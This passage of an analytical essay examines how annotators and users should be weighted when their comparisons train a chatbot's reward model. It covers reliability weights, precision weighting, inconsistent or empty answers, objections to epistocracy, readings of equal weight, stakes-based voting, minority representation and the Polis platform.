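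Independence is also a demanding assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same errors because they rely on the same evidence or were taught the same way. If five people all trust the same bad website, their judgments together should get roughly the weight of one person's.

In practice the developer has to estimate each $p_i$. An annotator who answers all three of her test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which gives her infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule based on such estimates is best for every possible set of true accuracies. A best rule does exist if the developer starts from a belief about how accurate people tend to be. If the developer initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, a person with $k$ right answers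 out of $m$ gets the weight $\ln\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$. This weight is 2.11 for 90 right out of 100, 1.61 for 9 out of 10, and zero for a newcomer with no answers yet. A developer who assumed that newcomers are right 80% of the time would start them at 1.39 instead. Low-activity annotators can therefore lose weight because of the developer's starting assumption, even when their work is as good as anyone's.

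### What annotators are for

Whether annotators' judgments have a right answer depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, called extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, annotators judge as the developer would if it had time to look at every case. Under evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either a fact or what a population thinks. Under authority, they decide the matter as a small legislature would, and their decision binds because they represent the public, even if the developer thinks it is wrong.

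The table shows what each job implies. The advice on recruitment and agreement checks is Coyne's, and the weights follow from it.

| Job | Whom to recruit | Agreement checks | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Compare with the developer's own labels | More for people who match the developer |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Useful, since accurate people should converge | More for accurate people |
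| Evidence about a population | A representative sample | Avoid, since real differences lower agreement | In proportion to the population |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Avoid, for the same reason | Equal, unless a fair procedure says otherwise |

Only the second row supports the reliability argument in its usual form. Extension also permits unequal weight, but it gives more weight to those who resemble the developer.

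Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined. A developer can't ask the public to decide and then remove people who decide differently. But evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict binds partly because jurors tend to get it right and partly because they were chosen at random.

Many projects never settle which job their annotators are meant to do. OpenAI described InstructGPT as aligned to its researchers' preferences, yet it told annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Some annotators will guess at company policy, others will use their own judgment, and others will imagine what the public thinks. They may then disagree even if they are all careful, and some would get lower reliability scores as a result. Coyne also warns that a developer could describe its annotators as independent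 while choosing people who agree with it. The developer would then seem to share responsibility for the chatbot's behavior while keeping most of the control.

### An error, an insult and a matter of taste

Suppose a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine. There is a right dose, and a pharmacist is more likely than a layperson to know it. Coyne recommends treating the annotators in this case as evidence about a fact. Laypeople who lose influence because they picked the wrong dose have little to complain about, since they wanted the right one and giving the pharmacist more weight helps them get it.

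Factual questions can have more than one defensible answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. An annotator from Sabah who answers 1963 would fail a test that accepts only 1957.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would give about 80%. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable when they don't have to choose one, but it is weak evidence that they agree on which ones.

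An insult is a harder case because "Is this offensive?" can mean different things. Coyne recommends treating offensiveness as a question about community standards, which calls for a representative sample and a percentage instead of a single verdict. A remark that 5% of the community finds degrading would then count as mostly acceptable, even if those 5% are the people it insults.

The remark's targets are probably better placed than others to judge whether it would hurt them. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, which holds that people's social position can let them notice things that others miss. Suppose two of ten annotators belong to the targeted group and judge such remarks correctly 90% of the time, while the other eight do so 60% of the time. If each annotator is weighted by the log-odds of being correct, the two have a combined weight of 4.4 and the eight have 3.2. The two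 should therefore prevail when the groups disagree, even though a headcount would favor the eight.

This depends on how the developer measures reliability. The Dawid-Skene model uses the same logarithmic weights but estimates each annotator's accuracy from agreement with the others, so it would probably give the two less weight. The calculation also assumes that the two make mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, they would count as one judge with a weight of 2.2, and the eight would outweigh them. Asking more members of the targeted group is safer than giving two of them a large weight.

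Questions of taste, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, have no right answer, so $p$, the probability that an annotator is right, has no meaning and the rule can't be applied. Coyne would let the developer decide, because no fact settles the matter and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. That may justify giving more weight to annotators who share the company's taste, but it doesn't make the others unreliable. The argument is weaker where style determines who can use an answer, because someone who reads with difficulty may need plain language, whatever tone the company prefers.

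A developer may instead want to know what its users like on average. That average has a true value, even though no one's taste is the correct one, so reliability might justify unequal weight in this case.

### Averaging people who differ

Suppose the developer wants to estimate how strongly users prefer brief answers on average. As with shrinkage, the best weights depend on the variance of true preferences between people, here called $t$, and the variance of a single comparison, here called $s$. An estimate from one person's $n$ comparisons has error variance $s/n$. The combined estimate is most precise when each person's weight is

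$$\frac{1}{t + s/n}.$$

These are called precision weights. The table sets $s=1$ and compares a person who gave 50 comparisons with one who gave five. The last column applies the weights to the ten-person example.

| Variance between people, $t$ | Weight of 50 comparisons relative to 5 | Share for A among the ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 3.6 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.18 to 1 | 0.44 |
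| Very large | 1 to 1 | 0.40 |

If everybody wants the same thing, $t$ is zero and each comparison is equally informative, whoever made it, so the weights are the same as in the pooled fit. When people want different things, the developer learns more by asking another person than by asking the same one again. In the example, A loses its lead once $t$ exceeds 0.34.

The second row matches the shrinkage formula with $k=20$, because precision weights are proportional to $n/(n+k)$, where $k=s/t$. So when people waver a lot and differ only modestly from one another, precision can justify a substantial discount for sparse data. The ten people in the example never waver, so equal weights are best for them. A developer should estimate $s$ and $t$ from repeated choices by many people before deciding how much to discount anyone.

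The formula also assumes that how much people contribute is unrelated to what they want. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are heavy users, who each give 50 comparisons and choose brief answers 58% of the time. The other half are light users, who each give five and choose brief answers 52% of the time, so the true average is 55%. With $k=20$ and 100 people, precision weights would reduce the standard error from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.6. But they would also pull the estimate 1.7 points toward the heavy users, making the total error larger than with equal weights. With 10,000 people, the standard errors would fall to 0.19 and 0.16 points, but the bias would still be 1.7.

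Precision is a good reason to discount light users only when the sample is small and light users want much the same things as heavy users. The developer can check the second condition by comparing the two groups' preferences. If the preferences differ, the developer can estimate each group's average separately, weighting users by precision within each group, and then combine the averages in proportion to the number of users in each group.

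### Answers that express no preference

Some recorded choices may express no preference. Discounting them takes no influence from the people who made them, because those people had no preference on the question to count. This is the strongest argument for discounting uncertain data, because it applies even to matters of taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues base this case on a long tradition in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked the same political question months apart. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to have answered to be cooperative.

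To look for the same thing in preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, with an average difference of 35. One person who wrote "Hello" rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 points, and later 15, to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

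The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real attitude and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that only repeated the question. The last case looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

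These numbers don't measure how common empty answers are, because the researchers selected only cases in which the scores differed. They also decided that a person had no attitude partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category. PRISM's participants scored several answers side by side, so the same greeting may have looked better or worse depending on what appeared next to it.

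Estimates of how often people contradict themselves vary widely. In the main analysis, 20% of PRISM's near-identical pairs differed by 15 points or more. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but far more pairs, 55% did.

Random answers do limited damage to a reward model. If 80% of people with a view prefer brief answers but 30% of all comparisons are answered at random, brief answers still win 71% of the time, though the fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. The damage is greater if people without a view follow a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. Brief answers then win only 56% of the time, and they would lose to longer ones if such people made up half of the pool.

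### Measuring inconsistency

Most datasets contain few exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues also devised an indirect measure. They applied it to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For person $a$ and theme $t$, with at least five ratings, the inconsistency ratio is

$$\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of equally many of } a\text{'s ratings drawn at random}}.$$

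A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of their ratings.

This ratio doesn't test whether people would give the same answer twice. Suppose a man rates a question about the warning signs of self-harm at 5 and a request for instructions at 95. His ratio for that theme will be high, even though he might give the same ratings tomorrow. A woman who rates everything about self-harm at 90 but varies on other themes will look very consistent.

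The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments lean toward permissiveness. But these annotators may instead be judging each prompt on its details, and so find fewer harmful than people who object to the whole topic. If so, discounting their ratings would take sides in a disagreement about harm. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers acknowledge that they do not yet know whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

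A single weight for each person is also imprecise, because reliability can vary by theme. In a statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between people. Someone who rates greetings almost at random may have firm and stable views about medical advice, so it would make more sense to discount only their answers about greetings.

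Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing consistency more directly by showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items again. In their example, this adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. But judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, which is easy to get from a paid annotator with 2,000 items but impossible from a user who gives five comparisons a year. Any reliability weight for low-activity users therefore has to come from an assumption about people like them.

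### Other reasons people contradict themselves

People can have preferences and still answer inconsistently. An annotator may read a vague question differently in the morning and the afternoon, and the remedy is a clearer question. If the cause is fatigue, the remedy is shorter sessions, or perhaps less weight on answers from the last hour. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. That is evidence against general carelessness as the explanation, but someone can pass a check and still tire later.

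Wording can also shift many people's ratings. PluriHarms includes two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which the researchers considered equivalent. One person rated the first at 100 and the second at 0. But the average rating was also 15 points lower for the second, which suggests that many people read the two versions differently.

A person's priorities may also conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model this by adding up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose someone's totals for the two options are 0.50 and 0.48 on one question, and 0.03 and 0.01 on another. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.02 both times, so it predicts the same near-random choices. But the person is torn on the first question, as someone would be between saving their mother and saving 1,000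 strangers, and indifferent on the second, as most people would be about whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

Repeated ratings can't distinguish a person who is indifferent from one who is torn, because both will waver. Discounting both people's answers is harmless for the indifferent person but would remove information from the questions that matter most to the torn one.

To find out whether people experience such conflict, Flanigan and Si reread interviews in which 20 people had decided who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two of their three decisions. The rate among annotators is probably lower, because choosing between patients is much harder than choosing between chatbot answers and because the signs included ordinary hedging.

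People can also look inconsistent because they care about the overall pattern of answers. Someone who wants a chatbot to treat two political parties evenly may welcome criticism of one party only if the chatbot is equally critical of the other, and a single comparison cannot record that condition.

Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say that they can't decide. They simulated people who, when forced to choose, flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or favored whichever option resembled themselves. The errors in the learned priorities ranged from 14% to 24% of the maximum possible, although the resulting decisions were only slightly worse on average. When the simulated people could report indecision instead, the system learned their priorities with fewer questions. With separate buttons for "I don't mind" and "I'm torn", even a user who gives five comparisons a year could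 report which applied, and a developer could drop the answers that reflect no preference without having to guess from inconsistency which those were.

### What a competence test also selects for

Political philosophers have long debated a similar proposal for elections. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated citizens extra votes, and philosophers now use the term "epistocracy" for systems that give knowledgeable people more power. David Estlund grants that education may improve a person's judgment. His demographic objection is that educated people may also be more likely to have other traits that worsen it, and extra votes would give those traits more influence too.

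In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens generalize this into an objection from selection bias, which applies whenever a procedure selects voters by their observed competence. Testing annotators can create the same problem. Suppose 100 annotators, half of them well-off and half with low incomes, judge whether budgeting advice would work for people on low incomes. The developer gives everyone a general-knowledge quiz.

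| Background | Number who pass | Accuracy of those who pass | Accuracy of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off | 40 of 50 | 42% | 40% |
| Low income | 10 of 50 | 77% | 75% |

People who pass the quiz are more accurate than others from the same background, but their average accuracy is 49%, compared with 58.5% for the whole pool. If people err independently, a majority of 101 annotators drawn from a population like the whole pool would be right about 96% of the time, compared with about 42% for 101 drawn from people like those who passed.

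*Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed* argues that unequal representation isn't unfair in itself and that some forms of epistocracy avoid harming disadvantaged groups. The developer can similarly repair the quiz by keeping only those who pass but giving each background half of the weight. Average accuracy then rises to 59.5%, slightly better than the original pool. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the reasoning behind the demographic objection also applies beyond epistocracy. An untested pool isn't neutral either, since the people who sign up for annotation work or click on feedback requests may share traits that affect their judgment.

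The repair works only for traits that the developer has recorded. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio, so balancing the pool by those traits would have left most of the 13-point gap between stricter and more permissive annotators. A developer can look for such a gap by comparing the average judgments of the people it plans to discount with everyone else's. Random errors would mostly cancel out. If the discounted people still lean clearly to one side, the developer needs to find out why before reducing their weight.

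## What equal weight requires when people give unequal amounts of data

Reliability is a poor reason to weight people unequally on questions of taste, and the obvious alternative is to weight them equally. But the philosophers and economists who defend equal weight usually assume that everyone submits one complete ballot. When one person gives 50 comparisons and another gives five, equal weight can mean several things, which don't all lead to the same answer.

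### Arguments for equal weight

The best-known formal argument concerns votes between two options, in which each person supports one option, supports the other or is indifferent. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. The rule always gives a result, which may be a tie.
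2. Swapping two people's votes never changes the result (anonymity).
3. Swapping the names of the options reverses the result (neutrality).
4. If an option is ahead or tied and one person moves toward it, it wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, under which only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, swapping the options' names doesn't change the count, so neutrality requires a tie. One more supporter for an option then breaks the tie in its favor, and further supporters can't undo the win. In the ten-person example, B wins by 6 to 4.

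Goodin and List (2004) note in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* that writers often cite this result as a general argument for majority rule. But the theorem assumes anonymity and does not justify it. If the four active people had ten votes each and the other six had one each, the rule would still meet the other three conditions, and A would win by 40 to 6.

Anonymity is also ambiguous when people supply unequal amounts of data. If one person supplies 50 comparisons and another supplies five, the pooled fit changes when they swap preferences but keep their numbers of comparisons, but not when they swap their complete records. May's theorem rules out the second kind of swap because it allows each person only one vote. A developer who appeals to the theorem must therefore have already decided that a person's ballot is their preference rather than their set of comparisons.

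The economist John Harsanyi took a different route in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each person's choices between risky prospects are consistent enough to represent with utility numbers, that the same holds for society's choices, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from an added constant:

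$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

The theorem does not determine the weights, so a weight of 50 for each active person and 5 for each low-activity person satisfies it as well as equal weights do. The weights are also meaningful only if people's utilities share a scale, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten gives the same sum.

Harsanyi derived equal weights by imagining someone choosing for society with "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, explains that equal weights maximize this person's expected utility. In the ten-person example, the chooser has a 60% chance of becoming someone who prefers B, and so picks B if everyone cares equally. A chooser who expected to become whoever made a randomly drawn comparison would have an 87% chance of preferring A. The equal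 weights come entirely from drawing people at random. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin found that another version of the argument, which starts from assessments of people's utility instead of from preferences, doesn't entail equal weights.

Other arguments start from what people owe one another. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, summarize one by the philosopher Thomas Christiano. He argues that people have interests in matters that only a whole group can settle, and that considering those interests equally requires giving each person equal power over those matters. Christiano also wants to insulate collective decisions from the distribution of economic resources. Weighting by volume makes decisions depend on that distribution when people with spare time or annotation contracts supply most of the comparisons. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* similarly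 argues that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power, whether or not it leads to good government.

A final argument is that giving some people less say can imply that they are worth less. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* quotes the political theorist Robert Dahl, who bases democracy on the judgment that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth". Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that a publicly acknowledged low standing in moral competence would seriously hurt most people, so they would treat everyone above a basic threshold as equally competent. This objection applies more to reliability weights, which are based on judgments about people, than to weighting by volume, which involves no such judgments and which few people know about.

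It also applies less to chatbots than to governments. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, asks whether a law's democratic origin can give people a duty to obey it where the state would otherwise have no authority, and nobody has a duty to obey a chatbot.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* questions equal weight more generally, since a developer might have reasons to weight some evaluators more, such as their greater experience or the fact that others merely copied someone's opinion. The paper leaves open whether democratic norms apply to AI feedback. They probably apply when annotators act as an authority on the public's behalf, but not when they only supply evidence about a fact.

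### Four readings of equal weight

Equal weight could mean giving the same weight to each comparison, each person, or each unit of preference strength. It could also mean that the final reward represents each person with equal accuracy. The table applies these readings to the ten-person example.

| What is equal | Result | Weight of an active person relative to a low-activity one |
|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | A wins, 200 to 30 | 10 to 1 |
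| Each person | B wins, 6 to 4 | 1 to 1 |
| Each unit of strength | A wins if its supporters care more than 1.5 times as much | The ratio of their strengths |
| Accuracy for each person | A tie | 1.5 to 1 |

The pooled fit counts each comparison equally, while dividing by $N_i$ counts each person equally, which is the reading of equal weight that May's theorem supports. But dividing by $N_i$ also counts someone with five accounts as five people. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by opening extra accounts. The pooled fit gives people no reason to do so, but only because one account can already supply as many comparisons as its owner likes.

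Harsanyi's imagined chooser would want to know how strongly people feel. The example can't show this, because all ten people always choose the same side. If people are asked directly, they may exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* describes someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, this person lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to their own opinion. Using the median removes the temptation to exaggerate, but then how strongly people feel no longer counts.

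Even honest comparisons can misrepresent what matters to people. Dai and Fleisig give the example of someone who prefers longer answers and answers without gender stereotypes, but cares much more that the reward gets the second preference right. Her comparisons may reveal the first preference as clearly as the second.

Equal accuracy is about how well the reward serves each person, while the other readings are about how much influence each person has. To predict all ten people equally well, the reward must give A and B the same score, so that it is right about each person half the time. Each of the four supporters of A then needs 1.5 times the weight of a supporter of B. If one supporter of B switched sides, the weights would change to restore the tie. No one could change the result unless their switch made the group unanimous, so everyone would have equal influence only because everyone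 had almost none. In May's terms, the rule lacks positive responsiveness. A large gap in accuracy is a useful warning sign that someone is being served badly, but making equal accuracy the target can reward a developer for serving some people worse.

No method can satisfy all four readings here, because the first favors A, the second favors B and the last requires a tie. For a shared reward on matters of taste, the arguments above best support counting each person equally.

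### When an equal vote has little effect

A person with an equal vote can still have little influence if the developer has to guess how they would vote. Suppose a woman chooses brief answers 70% of the time. The developer checks which style she chose more often in her data and casts her one vote for that style. The table shows how often that vote matches her actual preference, and how far it would move on average if she instead chose brief answers 30% of the time.

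| Comparisons | Vote is right | Average change if her preference reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.40 of a vote |
| 5 | 84% | 0.67 of a vote |
| 50 | Almost always | Almost a full vote |

With five comparisons, her equal vote has about two thirds of the effect of an active person's vote. As with shrinkage, averaging the recorded shares avoids this loss, because her share would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 on average no matter how few comparisons she gave.

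Someone who gave no comparisons can have a formal vote but no influence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* suggests training a model to predict people's ratings from their characteristics, then averaging its predictions over a simulated sample that matches the population. Each group is then weighted in proportion to its size, however few comparisons its members gave. But a retired farmer who took no part in the data collection would be represented by the ratings the model predicts for people like him, so the result would stay the same if he changed his mind.

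### Should people with more at stake count more?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. They therefore reject equal power as a general rule. Equal votes are a reasonable approximation in a general election, where everybody has a lot at stake, but on other questions they let people who are barely affected overrule people who are greatly affected. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself justify extra power, because stakes concern how well a person's life can go.

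They also prove that stakes can produce a consistent voting rule. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well off person $i$ is under option $x$, and let $f$ be a function that can give extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. On a choice between $x$ and $y$, person $i$ gets the weight

$$\big|f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))\big|.$$

If people vote according to their interests, the side with more weight also gains more in total. The winner is therefore the option with the higher sum of $f(I_i)$, so the rule cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as ordinary majority voting can.

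Weighing preferences by stakes instead of by headcount can reverse the result in the Pell Grant case, where mentioning the grant is worth 5 points to each of 20 low-income students and takes 0.2 points from each of 80 other customers. The chatbot omits the grant under a headcount because 80 of the 100 people are better off without the mention. It mentions the grant when stakes count, because the students gain 100 points in total and the other customers lose 16.

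Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is still needed when we have some idea of the stakes, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. For example, a developer can be confident that low-income students have more at stake in answers about financial aid before finding out which answers help them most. It could recruit more of those students for that topic or give them more weight on it, and then use their comparisons to choose between answers.

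But stakes are hard to measure, and a company doing the measuring could describe its most profitable customers as the ones with the most at stake. The number of comparisons a person provides is also a poor measure, since someone who asks one question about mixing medicines may have more at stake than someone who chats every day. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also favor weighted votes, but they reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting the weights and propose one based on personal autonomy. Stakes justify departing from equal weight when the difference is large and obvious, but equal weight is safer when the differences are small and open to dispute.

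Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't extend the principle to expertise. When people's interests differ, they want experts to have influence by persuading others, not through extra votes. They make an exception when everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in what they know, as with the pharmacist and the medicine dose.

### Have active people earned their influence?

Another defense of unequal weight is that active participants chose to take part. Everyone could have given feedback, so those who didn't can't complain about the result. On this view, fairness requires an equal opportunity to influence the reward, which people may use as much or as little as they like.

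Abstention can improve a decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40% minority with high stakes facing a 60% majority with low stakes. If the whole minority votes and more than a third of the majority stays home, the minority wins, as it would if votes were weighted by stakes. The same could happen with feedback requests if people dismissed those concerning answers they didn't care about.

Whether this defense works depends on why someone gave little data.

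A nurse who works double shifts may care a lot about the answers she gets but close every feedback window because a patient is waiting. Her silence is partly a choice, since a single click takes only seconds, but she doesn't have time to give 50 careful judgments, as other people do.

Paid annotators mostly don't choose how much influence to have. How much data they supply depends on how fast they work, how much they need the money and how many tasks the vendor sends them. A few crowdworkers supplied most of Anthropic's early data, and the company owed them payment for that work, but not a larger say in how a chatbot treats everyone else.

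Some people stop giving feedback because the chatbot serves them badly. Treating their silence as a free choice would let the system's failures reduce their influence over it. Other people were never asked for feedback, including customers who happened never to see a request and people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by what it tells others.

The defense works best for someone who often sees requests, has time to answer and doesn't care. Even then, it only justifies leaving out people who abstain, because a person who votes once hasn't agreed that her neighbor may vote ten times. Extra comparisons justify extra influence if they concern different questions, since someone who judges 50 questions can fairly have one vote on each. But in the ten-person example, all 50 comparisons concern the same choice.

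### The cost of noise

Equal weight can also make the reward less accurate for everyone. Suppose all ten people have the same tastes and each chooses B 60% of the time. Four again give 50 comparisons each, and six give five each. Pooling all the comparisons gives an estimate with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and about a 0.1% chance that the wrong answer wins. If each person counts equally, the standard error is 5.5 points and the chance is about 4%.

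In this case, nobody has a reason to insist on equal weight per person, because all ten want the same result and counting each comparison equally is more likely to produce it. Those who gave fewer comparisons lose influence, but that influence would only have pulled the estimate toward their random errors.

As with precision weights, the argument fails when active and less active people want different things, because no result is then better for everyone.

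More data can remove the conflict between equal weight and accuracy. Only 270 more comparisons would bring the six low-activity people up to 50 each. With millions of ordinary users, a developer could pay a random sample of the less active ones to give more comparisons.

### Minorities that always lose

Equal votes don't protect people who are always outvoted. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh concludes that simple majority rule conflicts with political equality. Even people who reject his view that members of a majority have more power because of their numbers can accept that a fair system should sometimes give a minority what it wants.

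A group that chooses several things at once can divide the choices between its majority and minority. Suppose the ten people choose five style rules for a chatbot. Four approve only rules that favor A-style answers, six approve only rules that favor B-style answers, and there are at least five rules of each kind. If the rules with the most approvals win, the majority gets all five.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a minimum standard for such choices. If $n$ people choose $k$ items and a group of at least $n/k$ people all approve some item, at least one of them must approve something in the final selection. Here $n/k$ is 2, so at least one of the four supporters of A must approve a selected rule. A stronger version of the standard guarantees that at least one of them approves two of the selected rules.

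Proportional Approval Voting meets both standards. It picks the selection with the highest total score, where a person who approves $h$ of the selected items contributes

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{h}.$$

Each additional rule adds less to the total when the person it suits already has several. Five B-style rules score 13.7, while three B-style and two A-style rules score 17, the highest possible total, and give the four people two fifths of the rules. MaxMin-RLHF trains for whichever group is worst off, regardless of group size, so it could favor the four much more or much less than this.

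A chatbot that must give a single answer can't divide it up in this way, but it can vary its answers across the many questions it receives. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* suggests rules that set probabilities, so the chatbot might answer in style A 40% of the time and style B 60%. It could also list several typical answers. Either approach would be sensible for a disputed political question but dangerous for a question about a medicine dose.

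A developer has to find a minority before representing it, and pooled comparisons may hide it. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that rank options a, b and c. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the totals don't show that the second consists of two opposed camps. Asking people for their favorite of the three would distinguish the populations, because b is the favorite of a third of the first and of nobody in the second. Recording who made each comparison would also work, because everyone in the second population who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, while only a third of those who prefer a to b in the first population do.

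### Ballots with most of the answers missing

Polis, an online platform for public consultations, has to place people who answered only some of the questions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can vote as often as they like, and some cast hundreds of votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the platform turns these votes into a map of opinion:

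1. It drops everyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
3. It finds the two dimensions along which people differ most and places each person on them.
4. It multiplies each person's distance from the center by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ the number that person voted on.
5. It groups people who are close together.

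Filling in averages is a form of shrinkage, because it pulls people with few votes toward the center and makes them look moderate. The fourth step moves them back out. With 98 statements, a person who voted on eight ends up 3.5 times as far from the center as before. This restores some of the distance that the averages removed, but if someone's eight votes happened to put them on the wrong side, it moves them further that way. Small and colleagues also reported a bug that weakened the correction in consultations where moderators had removed many statements.

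The seven-vote cutoff, described as somewhat arbitrary, has a larger effect on influence. Nearly 2,000 people took part in a 2015 consultation on how Taiwan should regulate Uber. After moderators removed about half of the statements and Polis dropped people with too few votes, 1,238 participants remained. More than a third were therefore left off the opinion map. The cutoff keeps unreliable positions off the map, but it also gives someone who cast six votes no more influence on it than someone who didn't take part.

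Polis protects minorities once it has placed them in a group. It measures consensus on a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, regardless of the groups' sizes. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one support a statement, it has 86.5% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.095. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36.

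Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, asked whether a platform could guarantee justified representation when people vote on only a few statements. In the Uber consultation, participants voted on an average of about 11 of 197 statements. A platform that decides in advance which statements to show can easily fail to guarantee it. Suppose half of the participants approve only statement 1, the other half approve both 2 and 3, and the platform must select two. If nobody votes on more than one of the three, each statement has 50% approval and the platform cannot tell them apart. A random choice will pick 2 and 3 a third of the time, leaving half of the participants without any statement they approve.

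Halpern and colleagues prove that for some selection sizes, a platform that doesn't adapt as votes arrive must ask a number of people that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would require about 2,000 times as many people. A platform that does adapt would need slightly more than twice as many. It starts with any selection, shows new participants those statements and some others, and estimates how much each outside statement would add to the proportional score. It then swaps in the best one and repeats until no statement would add much.

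The researchers tested this on 13 Polis datasets, with three selection sizes each. They filled in missing votes by collaborative filtering, then simulated participants who each voted on 20 statements. The best adaptive method met a demanding test of proportional representation in 83% of cases and came reasonably close in the rest. Picking the most approved statements failed the test in 38% of cases, even with complete votes. On a mixture of votes from a liberal and a conservative Reddit forum, picking the most approved comments left about a quarter of people with at most one comment they approved of out of ten. With full information, the proportional method did so for fewer than 10%.

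The guarantee assumes that each person the platform asks is a random draw from the population and votes on the same number of statements. It therefore covers incomplete ballots, but not ballots of unequal length or people who never take part. To use it, a developer would have to sample people at random and give each the same number of questions, instead of accepting as many answers as each person wants to give.

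Guarantees require even more data when some recorded votes are wrong. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) studies a different goal, selecting statements so that as many people as possible approve at least one. Even with complete ballots, no fast method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible coverage, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. When votes are missing but accurate, an adaptive method can come close to that guarantee with a number of questions that grows roughly in line with the number of statements. If a small share of the recorded votes are wrong, the number of questions grows roughly with the number of statements times the number of people, as it would if everyone were asked about every statement. On real Polis data, the paper's methods needed far fewer questions than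 the theory suggests, so the worst case may be rare.

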